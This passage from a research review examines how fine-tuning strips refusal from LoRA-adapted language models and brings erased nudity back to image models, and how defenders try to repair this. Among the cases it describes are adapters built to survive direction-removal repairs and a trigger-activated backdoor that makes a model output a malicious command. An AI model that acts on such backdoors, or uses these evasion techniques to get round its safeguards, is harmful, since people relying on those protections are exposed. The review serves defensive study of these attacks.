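The study is limited because it took all its harmful examples from one dataset, used at most 100 in any attack, and tested the full series of frozen boundaries only on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Repairing a finished adapter

A defender who has the finished adapter can try to remove only its harmful part. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix along 16 directions, which can be ranked by strength. When Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest directions from every adapted matrix in four models, the refusal rate returned to 76–100%. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two strongest directions account for far more of the adapter's total change than two random ones.

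The repair's success also depended on how the attacker had trained the adapter. On Llama-3.1-8B, the repair restored 99% of the original refusal rate when the adapter covered only the attention matrices, 74% when the adapter covered all seven matrices per layer, and 35% when such a seven-matrix adapter was trained for longer. Neither the wider coverage nor the longer training was designed to defeat the repair. When the attacker deliberately spread the weight change evenly over the adapter's 16 directions, removing the top two restored nothing.

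SafeLoRA, the defence that pulls an adapter back towards the directions added by safety training, does so with a projection. For each matrix, let V be the safety-trained model's weights minus the base model's, and let D be the adapter's change. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the defender computes

C = VVᵀ/σ₁²

where σ₁ is the strength of V's strongest direction, and replaces D with CD. The part of D that points along V's strongest direction survives in full. A direction that V uses half as strongly keeps a quarter of its size, and one that V does not use at all disappears. A threshold decides which matrices get this treatment: those where D and CD point in sufficiently different directions. The assumption is that V records what safety training did to the weights, though it also records everything else the model learned between the two versions, such as how to hold a conversation.

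This kind of projection also shrinks the adapter, to only 8 to 17% of its original size at the strictest setting. Some of the recovered refusal might come from the shrinking alone, since shrinking the adapter to zero restores the original model. To test this, the researchers shrank each matrix's change to the size that projection would have left, without altering its direction.

| Adapter trained on harmful data (Llama-3.1-8B) | Refusal after projection | Refusal after shrinking alone |
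|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all seven matrices per layer | 0.88–0.96 | 0.48–0.78 |
| Ordinary, attention matrices only | 0.80–0.94 | 0.28–0.70 |
| Change spread evenly over 16 directions | 0.94–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
| Two strongest directions removed repeatedly during training | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92–0.94 |

Projection worked better than shrinking alone on ordinary adapters, so V does contain some information about which changes harm refusal. Shrinking worked just as well as projection on the two adapters designed to survive the removal of their strongest directions. These adapters were also small, a little over a third of the size of the ordinary one in a direct comparison, which probably made them easy to make harmless by shrinking. Neither was designed to defeat projection, so the table doesn't show how well SafeLoRA would work against an attacker who prepares for it.

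### Attention or MLP matrices?

Researchers face the same problem of fair comparison when they ask which kind of matrix matters. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, repaired a backdoored LoRA adapter for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. A trigger phrase made the model output a malicious command. The attack succeeded on 60.4% of 240 test prompts with varied endings.

For each adapted matrix, Fu and Gao compared the adapter's output with and without a trigger, found the main direction u of the difference, and removed it from B:

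B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

Repairing all 168 matrices reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, as did repairing only the 72 MLP matrices. Repairing only the 96 attention matrices left it at 46.2%. The backdoor therefore appears to be in the MLPs.

But the MLP repair was also a much bigger intervention. It reduced the overall size of the adapter's B matrices by 16.22%, while the attention repair reduced it by 2.33%. Because the removed part is at right angles to what remains, Pythagoras' theorem implies that the MLP repair moved the matrices by about 55% of their original size and the attention repair by about 21%. Fu and Gao therefore repeated the comparison, limiting every repair to the size of the attention-only one.

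| Repaired part, equal size of change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Late layers (16–23) | 12.5% |
| All layers | 19.6% |
| MLP matrices only | 30.4% |
| Attention matrices only | 46.2% |
| No repair | 60.4% |
| Middle layers (8–15) | 66.7% |
| Early layers (0–7) | 70.8% |

The MLP matrices kept some advantage over the attention matrices, but most of the original gap had come from the size of the change. Depth now mattered more than matrix type, although the two overlap because the late layers contain both types of matrix. Repairing only the early or middle layers made the backdoor worse. Such partial repairs also raised the rate of false alarms, where the malicious command appears without a trigger, from 8.3% to as much as 66.7%.

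Even the complete repair mostly hid the backdoor. After one pass of training on five poisoned examples, the repaired model's attack success rate returned to 100%, while the original model's stayed at 0% after the same training. After a second pass, the original model also reached 100%. So even if removing a direction stops a behaviour, other parts of the model may also support it.

A backdoor in one small model is weak evidence about refusal in larger ones. The experiments of Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Their standard attack adapted only the four attention matrices in each layer and still removed refusal. Harmful training can therefore remove refusal without changing any MLP weights, though the MLPs may contribute when the adapter covers them.

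### Do fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests?

A model that stops refusing harmful requests may no longer recognise them as harmful, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. Two probing studies appear to reach different conclusions about which happens.

In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of the original Llama-2-chat-7B to distinguish harmful prompts paired with safe responses from harmless material. When they applied the same probes to LoRA fine-tuned versions of the model, accuracy dropped by more than 10% at every layer. They concluded that LoRA had altered the features that normally trigger a refusal.

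In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless examples of mathematics, code and general reasoning. After training, the 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the 7-billion-parameter model fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. A probe still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones with an accuracy of about 0.98, the same as before training.

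Zhu and colleagues trained a new probe for each model, whereas the SaLoRA probes came from the original model. This matters because a new probe can detect the information wherever it now is, while an old probe also fails if the information has only shifted. Suppose a probe gives harmful prompts a score of 2 and harmless prompts a score of −2, and classifies anything above 0 as harmful. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 3, harmful prompts score −1 and harmless ones −5. The two groups are as far apart as before, but the probe now labels everything harmless, and its accuracy on a balanced test falls to 50%.

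Lee and colleagues observed something similar after harmful fine-tuning. They also reused probes from the original models, but measured ranking as well as accuracy. In 72 tests across six models, the chance that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.75 to 0.995, where 0.5 is random. With the old cut-off, however, accuracy was 0.60 or lower in 49 of the 72 tests, and it tended to be lowest where the scores had shifted most. Resetting the cut-off with harmless prompts alone recovered part of the loss. On prompts new to the Llama probe, average accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.71.

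The choice between reused and retrained probes could therefore explain much of the conflict, but perhaps not all of it. The two studies used different models, and the SaLoRA probes classified prompts together with their responses, whereas the Qwen probes classified prompts alone. The training data also differ. Zhu and colleagues used long reasoning examples. The SaLoRA paper does not specify the data behind its probing result, though its safety tests used Alpaca, a set of harmless general instructions. Training new probes on the SaLoRA models would help test whether probe reuse explains the conflict.

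The ability to recognise harm may also have little to do with safety training. Lee and colleagues found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well in three base models without safety training (0.907 to 0.944 on the ranking measure) as in their safety-trained versions (0.946 to 0.976). Even a classifier that only counted the words in the prompts reached about 0.84. Most of this ability comes from ordinary pretraining, so a model can keep it after an attack and still have lost its safeguard.

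#### The decision to refuse

Zhu and colleagues therefore trained another probe to predict whether the model would refuse. In the original models, this probe did better than always guessing the more common outcome, but after reasoning training it did no better at any layer. They conclude that the model still recognises harm but no longer acts on it. The models still fulfilled only a fifth to a quarter of the harmful requests, so the paper's description of refusal as falling to chance level applies to the probe's predictions, not to the models' behaviour.

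The probe was not very strong to start with. The original 3-billion-parameter model fulfilled only 26 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was already right about 91% of the time. The first layer at which the probe clearly beat its baseline scored 0.923 against 0.917. The drop may also have a simpler explanation. The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, but after training, the models often wrote out their reasoning before they answered and may have made the decision then. In the smaller model, 41.7% of the responses with written reasoning were harmful, compared with 1.9% of those without it. Across the two models, two thirds of the harmful responses with written reasoning mentioned safety or ethics, which does support the idea that the models recognised the problem and went ahead.

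To find the layers involved, Zhu and colleagues compared how much each layer's activations had changed on harmful and on harmless prompts. The change was most specific to harmful prompts in layers 20 to 26 of 36 in the smaller model and layers 15 to 19 of 28 in the larger one. They then repeated the training with a penalty for shifting those layers' activations along the direction that separates refusal from compliance. In the larger model, this cut the harmful rate from 25.3% to 11.3%, slightly below its level before training. In the smaller model, the rate fell only from 20.3% to 18.7%, because the shift persisted in the layers above. Extending the penalty to layers 19 to 32 brought the rate back to the original 10.0%.

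The smaller model's result resembles the moving damage that Lee and colleagues found under harmful training, but here a wider penalty was enough, perhaps because the harmless data did not reward compliance. The effect is also not general, since similar reasoning training did not increase harmfulness in two 14-billion-parameter Qwen runs or in one model each from the Gemma and Ministral families.

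#### Keeping the adapter away from safety features

Li and colleagues used their probing result to design SaLoRA, a defence for users who want to keep a model safe. Before training, they run about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model and record the 32 strongest directions in each adapted matrix's output. They collect these directions in a matrix U and place a fixed filter, I − UUᵀ, after the adapter, which prevents the adapter from adding anything along them.

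After training on harmless Alpaca data at rank 16, Llama-2-chat-7B gave unsafe answers to 23.7% of harmful prompts with ordinary LoRA, 15.7% with SafeLoRA and 3.5% with SaLoRA. The old probes were also about as accurate on the SaLoRA model as on the original. The features and refusal were thus preserved together, which gives the SaLoRA account some support. But the harmful prompts for the filter and the test came from the same collection, so the defence may work less well on other kinds of request.

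### Adding refusals back through a few layers

Researchers can also ask which layers are enough to restore safety. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, begin by measuring whether each layer supports refusal or works against it. They scale one layer's attention and MLP weights up by a fraction α, then down by the same fraction, and count refusals each time. The test prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, such as "kill time". The layer's score is

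κ = max over α of (refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down)/α

with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. If a layer produced 60 refusals when scaled up by 10% and 40 when scaled down, the value for that α would be 20/0.1, or 200. A positive score means that strengthening the layer makes the model refuse more, while a negative score means that it makes the model refuse less.

In Llama-3.1-8B, most layers scored near zero, while a few were clearly positive and a few clearly negative. Earlier methods identified layers that matter to refusal without distinguishing those that support it from those that suppress it. The score is still biased towards positive values because it takes the maximum, so a layer with a small positive result at one α and a large negative result at the other counts as positive. The prompts are also harmless, so the score measures excessive caution, which may not depend on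 the same layers as refusing a dangerous request.

Zhang and colleagues then took models fine-tuned with LoRA on a mix of harmful examples and ordinary task data. They trained a second adapter on only two layers, those with the highest and lowest scores, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A separate test switches this adapter on only when a prompt resembles known harmful ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 20% of the training data harmful, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 11.54% to 0.08%. Accuracy on the user's task stayed at about 92%, largely because the adapter stays off for ordinary prompts.

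Two layers were thus enough to restore refusal, even though the harmful adapter had not been confined to them. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* similarly reports that applying LoRA to only the MLP matrices, or only the middle layers, was enough to add refusals to a reasoning model. Like the attacks, safety training can evidently work through several parts of the network, so success in one part doesn't show that the original safeguard was there.

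### What it means for a part to drive the damage

A claim that certain layers "drive" the loss of safeguards could refer to where the model represents harm or refusal, where training changes the weights most, or where a repair succeeds. Lee and colleagues measured all three and found that they did not coincide. When they doubled the harmful examples from 50 to 100, most of the weight change moved to deeper layers in all four models they examined, but the average transition depth stayed the same. The last layer at which the original model adds to its internal signal for refusal was above the transition depth in two models and below it in two.

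Knowing which layers an attack needs, and which are enough for it, is more useful to a developer deciding what to protect. With 100 harmful examples, the attack did not need the layers below the transition depth. Training only the lowest four layers was enough to cut refusal to 32% or less on all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Training only the top four removed most refusals on five of the six models, but on several of these the answers were rarely harmful. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, at most 2% were unsafe.

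OLMo-2-13B was the exception. It still refused 57 to 69% of harmful requests when the attacker could train only the top four layers, and at least 90% when only the last layer was trainable. Freezing layers can therefore protect some models if it leaves almost nothing to train, but it can't protect them once the weights are public.

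## Fine-tuning tests on image models whose unsafe concepts were erased

Image models such as Stable Diffusion don't refuse requests, and the closest equivalent safeguard in their weights is concept erasure. Erasure may leave most of the ability to draw nudity in place, just as refusal training leaves most harmful knowledge in place.

### What erasure trains a model to do

At each step of generation, the denoiser predicts the noise in the unfinished image. Let u be its prediction without a prompt and c its prediction when the prompt names a concept. The difference, c − u, is what the prompt contributes. Image generators normally exaggerate it and use

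u + w(c − u)

with w above 1, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

ESD, the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues, takes u and c from the frozen original and trains the edited model to respond to the same prompt with

u − η(c − u)

where η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose that, for one number in the image, the frozen model predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "nudity". If η is 1, the edited model learns to predict −0.1. The word used to add 0.3 and now subtracts 0.3, which steers the picture away from nudity. A related method, SDD, uses u itself as the target, so the word contributes nothing.

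These targets specify the model's prediction for certain prompts, but not what should happen to the weights that render bare skin. Training can reach the target by changing the response to those prompts while leaving most of those weights unchanged. ESD suppresses nudity on many prompts that never mention it, so it does more than block one word. But the edited model starts from weights that could draw nudity and may not move far from them, so a little more training might restore that ability.

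### Harmless drawings that bring nudity back

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that this happens. The researchers erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and SDD, then fine-tuned the erased models for 5,000 steps on one of three sets of up to about 1,000 animation-style pictures. None of the sets contains nudity, but they differ in how close they come to it. The Pokémon set has no humans, the Naruto set shows human characters from a comic series, and the third set has illustrations from the website Danbooru, a few of which have sexual overtones. The researchers reviewed the images and captions by hand.

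The table gives the percentage of generated images in which NudeNet detected exposed body parts, averaged over four sets of test prompts. "Full" means both the erasure and the later training changed all the denoiser's weights, and "LoRA" means both used adapters.

| Model | Before | After Pokémon | After Naruto | After Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, nothing erased | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
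| ESD, full | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, LoRA | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, full | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
| SDD, LoRA | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

In each of the four erased models, nudity increased after training on every dataset, least with Pokémon, more with Naruto and most with Danbooru. The same training made the unerased control model slightly less explicit. The drawings therefore did not teach nudity, and the increases must have come from weakened erasure.

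Recovery was more complete on openly sexual prompts than on average. On the most explicit prompt set, the fully trained ESD model rose from 24% to 71% after training on Danbooru, close to the 77% that the unerased model reached after the same training. Even on prompts with no sexual content, the LoRA version of SDD rose from 1% to 19%.

Three datasets are too few to establish how recovery depends on closeness to the erased concept, and these three differ in variety and subject matter. Recovery followed closeness to nudity less regularly when Kim and colleagues used ESD to erase a broader group of harmful concepts. LoRA training raised the share of images that the Q16 classifier judged inappropriate from 41.4% to 60.3% with Pokémon, 70.1% with Naruto and 69.4% with Danbooru. These figures are compatible with the main result, because Danbooru comes closest to nudity but not necessarily to other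 kinds of harm.

The main table can't be used to compare the damage from LoRA and full fine-tuning, because the erasure method changes along with the training method. A separate comparison using Pokémon images applied both to the same ESD model, whose erasure used full training and which produced nudity in 1.8% of images. LoRA raised the rate to 2.3% and full fine-tuning to 2.9%. When both the erasure and the fine-tuning used LoRA, the rate rose from 0.7% to 5.8%. LoRA fine-tuning was therefore no more damaging than full fine-tuning, but an erasure stored in an adapter seems to have been easier to undo. These differences are small for a detector that, as the researchers warn, sometimes mistakes round objects for breasts.

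The number of training images, which Kim and colleagues varied from 5 to 848, also mattered. Small sets weakened the erasure early in training, but nudity then declined as the model overfitted to the few images. Larger sets led to more unsafe images over time. Testing a model only at the end of training can therefore miss the point at which it produces the most unsafe images.

They also applied LoRA to FLUX.1 [dev], a newer transformer model whose makers have not published how they made it safe. After 1,500 steps on Pokémon images, it generated more explicit pictures, but the paper shows only selected examples and gives no rate. The result for artists' signatures is clearer. When the model was prompted for a signed portrait, 3% of its images had a signature before fine-tuning and 25% did after 2,000 steps, although none of the Pokémon training images had one.

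### What the new adapter had learned

Kim and colleagues then examined the adapters separately. Let W₀ be the original weights, S the safety adapter that erases nudity, and F an adapter trained on harmless images while S was attached. The model that the user ends up with is

W₀ + S + F

Subtracting an adapter reverses its effect. The model W₀ − S generated explicit images from a prompt that was suggestive but did not ask for nudity, as expected if S suppresses nudity. Less obviously, W₀ − F generated less nudity than W₀, even when the prompt asked for it. F seemed to contain something close to the opposite of S, although it was trained only on images of Pokémon.

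The paper supports these subtractions only with sample images, but it reports measurements from a related experiment. The researchers trained one adapter on five photographs of sneakers while S was attached to the model and another on the same photographs without S, then added each to the original model. Given a sexual prompt, the model produced harmful images 62% of the time with the first adapter and 32% with the second. Training on sneakers thus produced an adapter that pushed the model towards nudity, but only when there was an erasure to counteract during training.

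A likely reason is that S also distorts the model's predictions for harmless pictures, especially pictures of people, so cancelling part of S is a quick way for fine-tuning to reduce the prediction error on the training images. This would explain why drawings of people undid more of the erasure than drawings of Pokémon. It also fits with nudity returning before the model had learned the animation style.

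### Training with the safety adapter detached

If F learns to cancel S, the obvious remedy is to remove S during training. Kim and colleagues call this Modular LoRA. The user trains a new adapter, F*, on W₀ alone and attaches S again only to generate images:

W₀ + S + F*

The modular version worked well on harmless data. Averaged over the three datasets, the nudity rate was 6.1% with ESD and 1.8% with SDD, compared with 17.1% and 29.1% for ordinary LoRA. Some of the effect of closeness remained, as the ESD model's rate still rose from 4.5% to 8.5% after fine-tuning on Danbooru. In a test on learning new subjects from a few pictures, the modular version did about as well as full fine-tuning.

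Modular LoRA would not stop a user who wants the nudity back, because that user can leave S off. Training with it also requires W₀, the unerased model, so an open-weight release designed for Modular LoRA would give everyone the unsafe model with a detachable safeguard. The developer of a new model could publish only the merged weights, W₀ + S, and keep W₀ private. But users could then no longer train without S, so they would have to use ordinary fine-tuning, with its problems. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, keeping W₀ private is not possible because it is already public.

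Modular LoRA makes more sense for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, trains adapters for customers and always attaches S before generating images. But Kim and colleagues tested S only against adapters trained on harmless images, so an adapter trained on explicit images might override it. They exclude deliberate misuse from their paper's scope, suggest that companies filter harmful uploads, and concede that open-weight models may be unavoidably vulnerable.

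### Other erasure methods

ESD and SDD are not unusually fragile. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) also describes erased concepts returning after further training. In *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They fine-tuned each erased model on ten related concepts in sequence, with 50 generated images per concept, and used a classifier to remove any image that showed the erased concept.

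For nudity, they generated images from 20 test prompts and measured how often a classifier found it. The original model's rate was 95%.

| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After four concepts | After ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 24% | 76% | 73% |
| MACE | 16% | 68% | 70% |
| Receler | 0% | 53% | 61% |
| SA | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| SPM | 72% | 76% | 73% |

SPM had barely removed nudity in the first place, so its results are less informative than those for ESD, MACE and Receler. Most of the recovery came from the first four concepts, which were also the most closely related to the erased concept. This is consistent with the comparison by Kim and colleagues, but the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the effect of closeness from that of the amount of training.

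*The Illusion of Unlearning* counts a concept as revived only if the new images both show it and match their prompts almost as well as the original model's images do. By this rule, MACE and Receler resisted the revival of nudity, even though the classifier found it in 70% of MACE's images and 61% of Receler's. The classifier's figures matter more for judging a safeguard, but the poor match with the prompts may mean that some images were too distorted for the classifier to judge properly.

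Some erasures held for harmless objects. After golf balls were erased with UCE, a method that directly recalculates certain cross-attention weights, they returned in only 11% of images, compared with 98% for the original model. UCE also kept dogs to 5% and Pikachu to 2%. But this is weak evidence about nudity, for which the study reports no UCE result. Receler, which the study tested on both golf balls and nudity, kept golf balls to 4%, while nudity rose to 61%.

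Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, found the same weakness after 200 steps of full fine-tuning on two datasets that they treat as harmless: DreamBench++, which contains pictures for testing personalised generation, and DiffusionDB, a collection of images that people generated with Stable Diffusion. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet detected sexual content, using 931 prompts. The unerased model's rate was 36.0%. These prompts differ from those of Kim and colleagues, and most are not openly explicit, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

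| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 |
| RACE | 3.1 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| RECE | 4.3 | 7.4 | 11.6 |
| Receler | 6.3 | 14.2 | 18.3 |

A low nudity rate before fine-tuning did not predict a low rate afterwards. AdvUnlearn started with the lowest rate but ended with a higher rate than most other methods on DiffusionDB, while RECE started in the middle and ended lowest on both datasets. A developer who chooses an erasure method by its rate before fine-tuning may therefore choose one that fails quickly once the model is fine-tuned.

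Every method also did worse on DiffusionDB than on DreamBench++. Li and colleagues cite the publisher's assurance that DreamBench++ contains no harmful images, but they don't describe checking the 100 image-caption pairs they took from DiffusionDB for such images. Some of the extra nudity might therefore come from the training images.

### Training on unsafe images

Kim et al. and George et al. trained only on harmless images. Their results show that erasure had not removed the models' ability to draw nudity, but they don't measure how much further an attacker could get with explicit images. Training on explicit images can measure this, but it may also teach the model something new.

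Li and colleagues also replaced part of each harmless dataset with sexually explicit images, in proportions up to 100%, and repeated the fine-tuning. Harm increased with the proportion of explicit images for every method. When at least 20% of the images were explicit, most of the erased models had a harm rate close to the unerased model's.

A malicious user would have no reason to stop at 20%. Pan, Gao and colleagues had already found that malicious fine-tuning makes erased models unsafe again (*Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*). Li and colleagues report that earlier studies largely restored the unsafe ability in as few as 20 training steps on harmful images. Since so few steps were enough, the training probably recovered an ability the models still had, as with the language models that complied after 64 examples.

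Li and colleagues used full fine-tuning for their tests on explicit images, and only harmless images for their LoRA tests. Their study therefore doesn't measure how a LoRA adapter trained on explicit images would affect an erased model. Such an adapter would probably weaken the erasure at least as much as one trained on Naruto characters, but any estimate of the size of the effect would be a guess.

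### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues designed a defence against malicious fine-tuning that tries to separate clean and harmful images inside the model to make unsafe content harder to relearn. Li and colleagues tested its two versions and found that training on harmless data still raised nudity to between 22% and 28%. The defence also noticeably reduced the quality of ordinary images.

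Their own method, ResAlign, simulates fine-tuning during the erasure, much as TAR does for language models. Let θ be the model's weights and θ′ the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning. ResAlign minimises

H(θ) + αR(θ) + β[H(θ′) − H(θ)]

H measures how well the model can still reconstruct unsafe images, and R measures how much its predictions for ordinary prompts differ from the original model's. The last term penalises any unsafe ability that returns during the simulated training. Each round uses a different mix of data, training method and settings, so that the protection does not depend on one kind of fine-tuning.

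The difficult part is to work out how a change in θ affects θ′, which lies many training steps away. Tracing every step takes so much memory that one large GPU could handle only three. Li and colleagues instead assume that fine-tuning stays close to its starting point, and treat θ′ as the weights that minimise

L(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/2γ

where L is the fine-tuning loss and γ controls how far the weights may move. They can then calculate the effect from the final weights alone. A cruder shortcut, which assumes that any change in θ carries over unchanged to θ′, left nudity at 16% after DiffusionDB, compared with 7% for the full method.

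They also offer an explanation of why ordinary erasure is fragile. If fine-tuning moves d weights by a small random amount of typical size σ, the average increase in H is approximately

(σ²/2d) × Tr(∇²H)

The trace, Tr(∇²H), adds up how sharply H curves along each weight. The slope of H averages out because random moves go uphill as often as downhill, leaving only the curvature. An erased model in a narrow valley of H can therefore become unsafe after almost any small change, while one in a flat region is safer. This may be part of the explanation, but the sneaker experiment suggests that the changes are not random. If harmless training specifically cancels the erasure, the slope also matters.

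ResAlign held up well on harmless data. Nudity rose from 0.1% to 1.9% after DreamBench++ and 6.9% after DiffusionDB. In another test, the researchers tried to defeat the defence by pushing the weights away from their starting point, in two variants. This achieved little more than ordinary fine-tuning, but it allows a direct comparison of harmless and explicit training images:

| Images used to fine-tune the ResAlign model | Nudity afterwards |
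|---|---|
| DreamBench++ | 2.8–2.9% |
| DiffusionDB | 5.1–5.2% |
| Sexually explicit images | 23.8–24.0% |

Fine-tuning on explicit images restored four to nine times as much nudity as fine-tuning on the other two sets and took the model two thirds of the way to the unerased model's 36.0%, even though ResAlign's simulated fine-tuning had included some unsafe images. Li and colleagues acknowledge that harm inevitably rises when all the training data is unsafe. They argue that complete protection may be impossible because an attacker can teach the model the erased content as a new subject, and these models easily learn new subjects from a few pictures.

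ResAlign makes the model worse at reconstructing unsafe images, so unsafe prompts, and some harmless prompts that resemble them, produce distorted pictures with mosaic-like patterns. Li and colleagues tried replacing this part of the method with ESD's target, which gives more natural images. With this change, the nudity rate was 6.1% before LoRA training and rose to 8.2% and 11.8% after training on the two harmless datasets.

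Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Li and colleagues also applied ResAlign to newer models and fine-tuned them with LoRA on the same two harmless datasets. Nudity rose from 3.3% to 4.4% and 5.9%, respectively, on SDXL, a larger successor, and from 0.4% to 3.1% and 7.8% on Stable Diffusion 2.0. They did not report how SDXL behaves after ordinary erasure, so these results show that the defence also works on SDXL but not how much it helps. Changing the architecture does not seem to make erasure permanent. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recovered erased concepts, including nudity and violence, from both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the transformer-based FLUX.1.

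## Training experiments with filtered data: can fine-tuning supply what was left out?

Erased image models recover easily because they learned the unsafe content before erasure and their weights still hold the ability to generate it. Fine-tuning only has to weaken whatever blocks that ability. A developer can instead filter the training data so that the model never learns the content. Fine-tuning then has to teach it, which is harder.

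If this is right, a suppressed ability should return after a few examples, and harmless data may be enough, as when fine-tuning on drawings brought nudity back. Content missing from the training data should take longer to teach, and the attacker needs examples of it.

Filters miss some of the data they are meant to remove, and models can learn from the little that remains. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned some basic French from short quotations in its English training documents.

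### Image models trained on different shares of unsafe images

Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model from scratch several times, changing only the training images. The classifier LlavaGuard flagged 96,000 of the 7.94 million original images (1.2%) as unsafe. The researchers removed these for one version and repeated them in others to raise the unsafe share. Each model generated 10,000 images, 1,000 from safe prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Four classifiers judged the outputs, and the table gives LlavaGuard's results.

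| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Unsafe training images increased unsafe output only under adversarial prompts. Even with those prompts, most of the unsafe output remained when the training set contained no flagged images. The effect also levelled off, as raising the unsafe share from 5% to 9.6% added less than one point.

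The difference between the first two rows is reliable, because the two models' results did not overlap. Friedrich and colleagues trained each version with five random seeds and generated five sets of images from each trained model. Each version's 25 results ranged from 11.4 to 20.1% with filtering and from 20.6 to 22.9% without it. The filtered model's results varied widely, so 16.6% is only a rough estimate of what filtering achieves.

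The share of unsafe images seems to matter more than their number. When the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a set of only one million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. This comparison is flawed because every model trained for the same number of steps, so the model with the smaller set was trained on each unsafe image about eight times as often. A further run addressed this by doubling the length of training on a set with 0.6% unsafe images. This doubled the exposure, but unsafe output stayed at around 18.4%.

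Some kinds of unsafe content depended more than others on unsafe training images. Raising the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6% increased nudity from 2.7% to 5.1% of all outputs. Weapons rose only from 2.9% to 3.7%, although they were the largest group of unsafe images in the original data. Perhaps the model can learn to draw a gun from pictures that pass the filter, but needs explicit pictures to draw nudity well.

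### What the text encoder contributes

Filtering changed only what the denoiser learned. The text encoder, T5-Gemma, was pretrained on other data, and the researchers kept it frozen. To measure the encoder's influence, they retrained the model with CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP already trained to suppress unsafe meanings.

| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, filtered data | Unsafe outputs, original data |
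|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

CLIP and SafeCLIP share an architecture, so comparing them is a fairer test of the encoder's safety training than the drop from 16.6% to 9.6% that Friedrich and colleagues emphasise. In that comparison, safety training removed about five points on either dataset. Filtering the images removed about four points with T5-Gemma or CLIP, and slightly less with SafeCLIP. Each measure therefore helped even when the other was already in place.

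The researchers then looked inside the encoder, T5-Gemma, for the source of the remaining unsafe output. They averaged its vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference between the two averages as an "unsafe direction", and removed that direction while the filtered model generated images. Unsafe output was 15.6% before removal and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%.

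So no single direction of this kind was responsible for the effect. This suggests but doesn't prove that the denoiser is responsible, since it has to generate the image whatever the encoder supplies. The encoder could still spread the same information over several directions, and SafeCLIP shows that changing the whole encoder does help. Images that the filter missed explain only a little of the unsafe output, because a stricter filter lowered it by 1.5 points when the training sets were the same size.

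### Safe training data that raised unsafe output

Friedrich and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on about 3,100 attractive images that none of the four classifiers had flagged. They do not describe this as LoRA training. Unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data and from 20.6% to 26.6% for the model trained on the original data, so the advantage from filtering shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

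The safer encoder, SafeCLIP, didn't prevent the rise. In a shorter run of 1,000 steps, the filtered model with SafeCLIP went from 9.2% to 18.6%, and the one with T5-Gemma went from 15.8% to 24.5%. The rate with SafeCLIP stayed lower but rose by about as much. If the encoders stayed frozen, as they had in the original training, the change must be in the denoiser.

These images could not have taught the model what nudity or violence looks like. The model may already have held the necessary parts and become better at assembling them. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so the classifier flagged more of them. That may be right, but the filtered model's unsafe rate had fallen during its original training, from 33.5% after 25,000 steps to 15.6% after 100,000. Classifier errors may also play a part. When the researchers fine-tuned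 the SafeCLIP model for the full 20,000 steps, its images broke down into artifacts that set off the classifier, so they used the shorter run.

Whatever the cause, a model that rarely produces unsafe images at release may produce them more often after fine-tuning, even when the developer filtered the original data and the user trains only on safe images.

### Teaching an image model a missing concept

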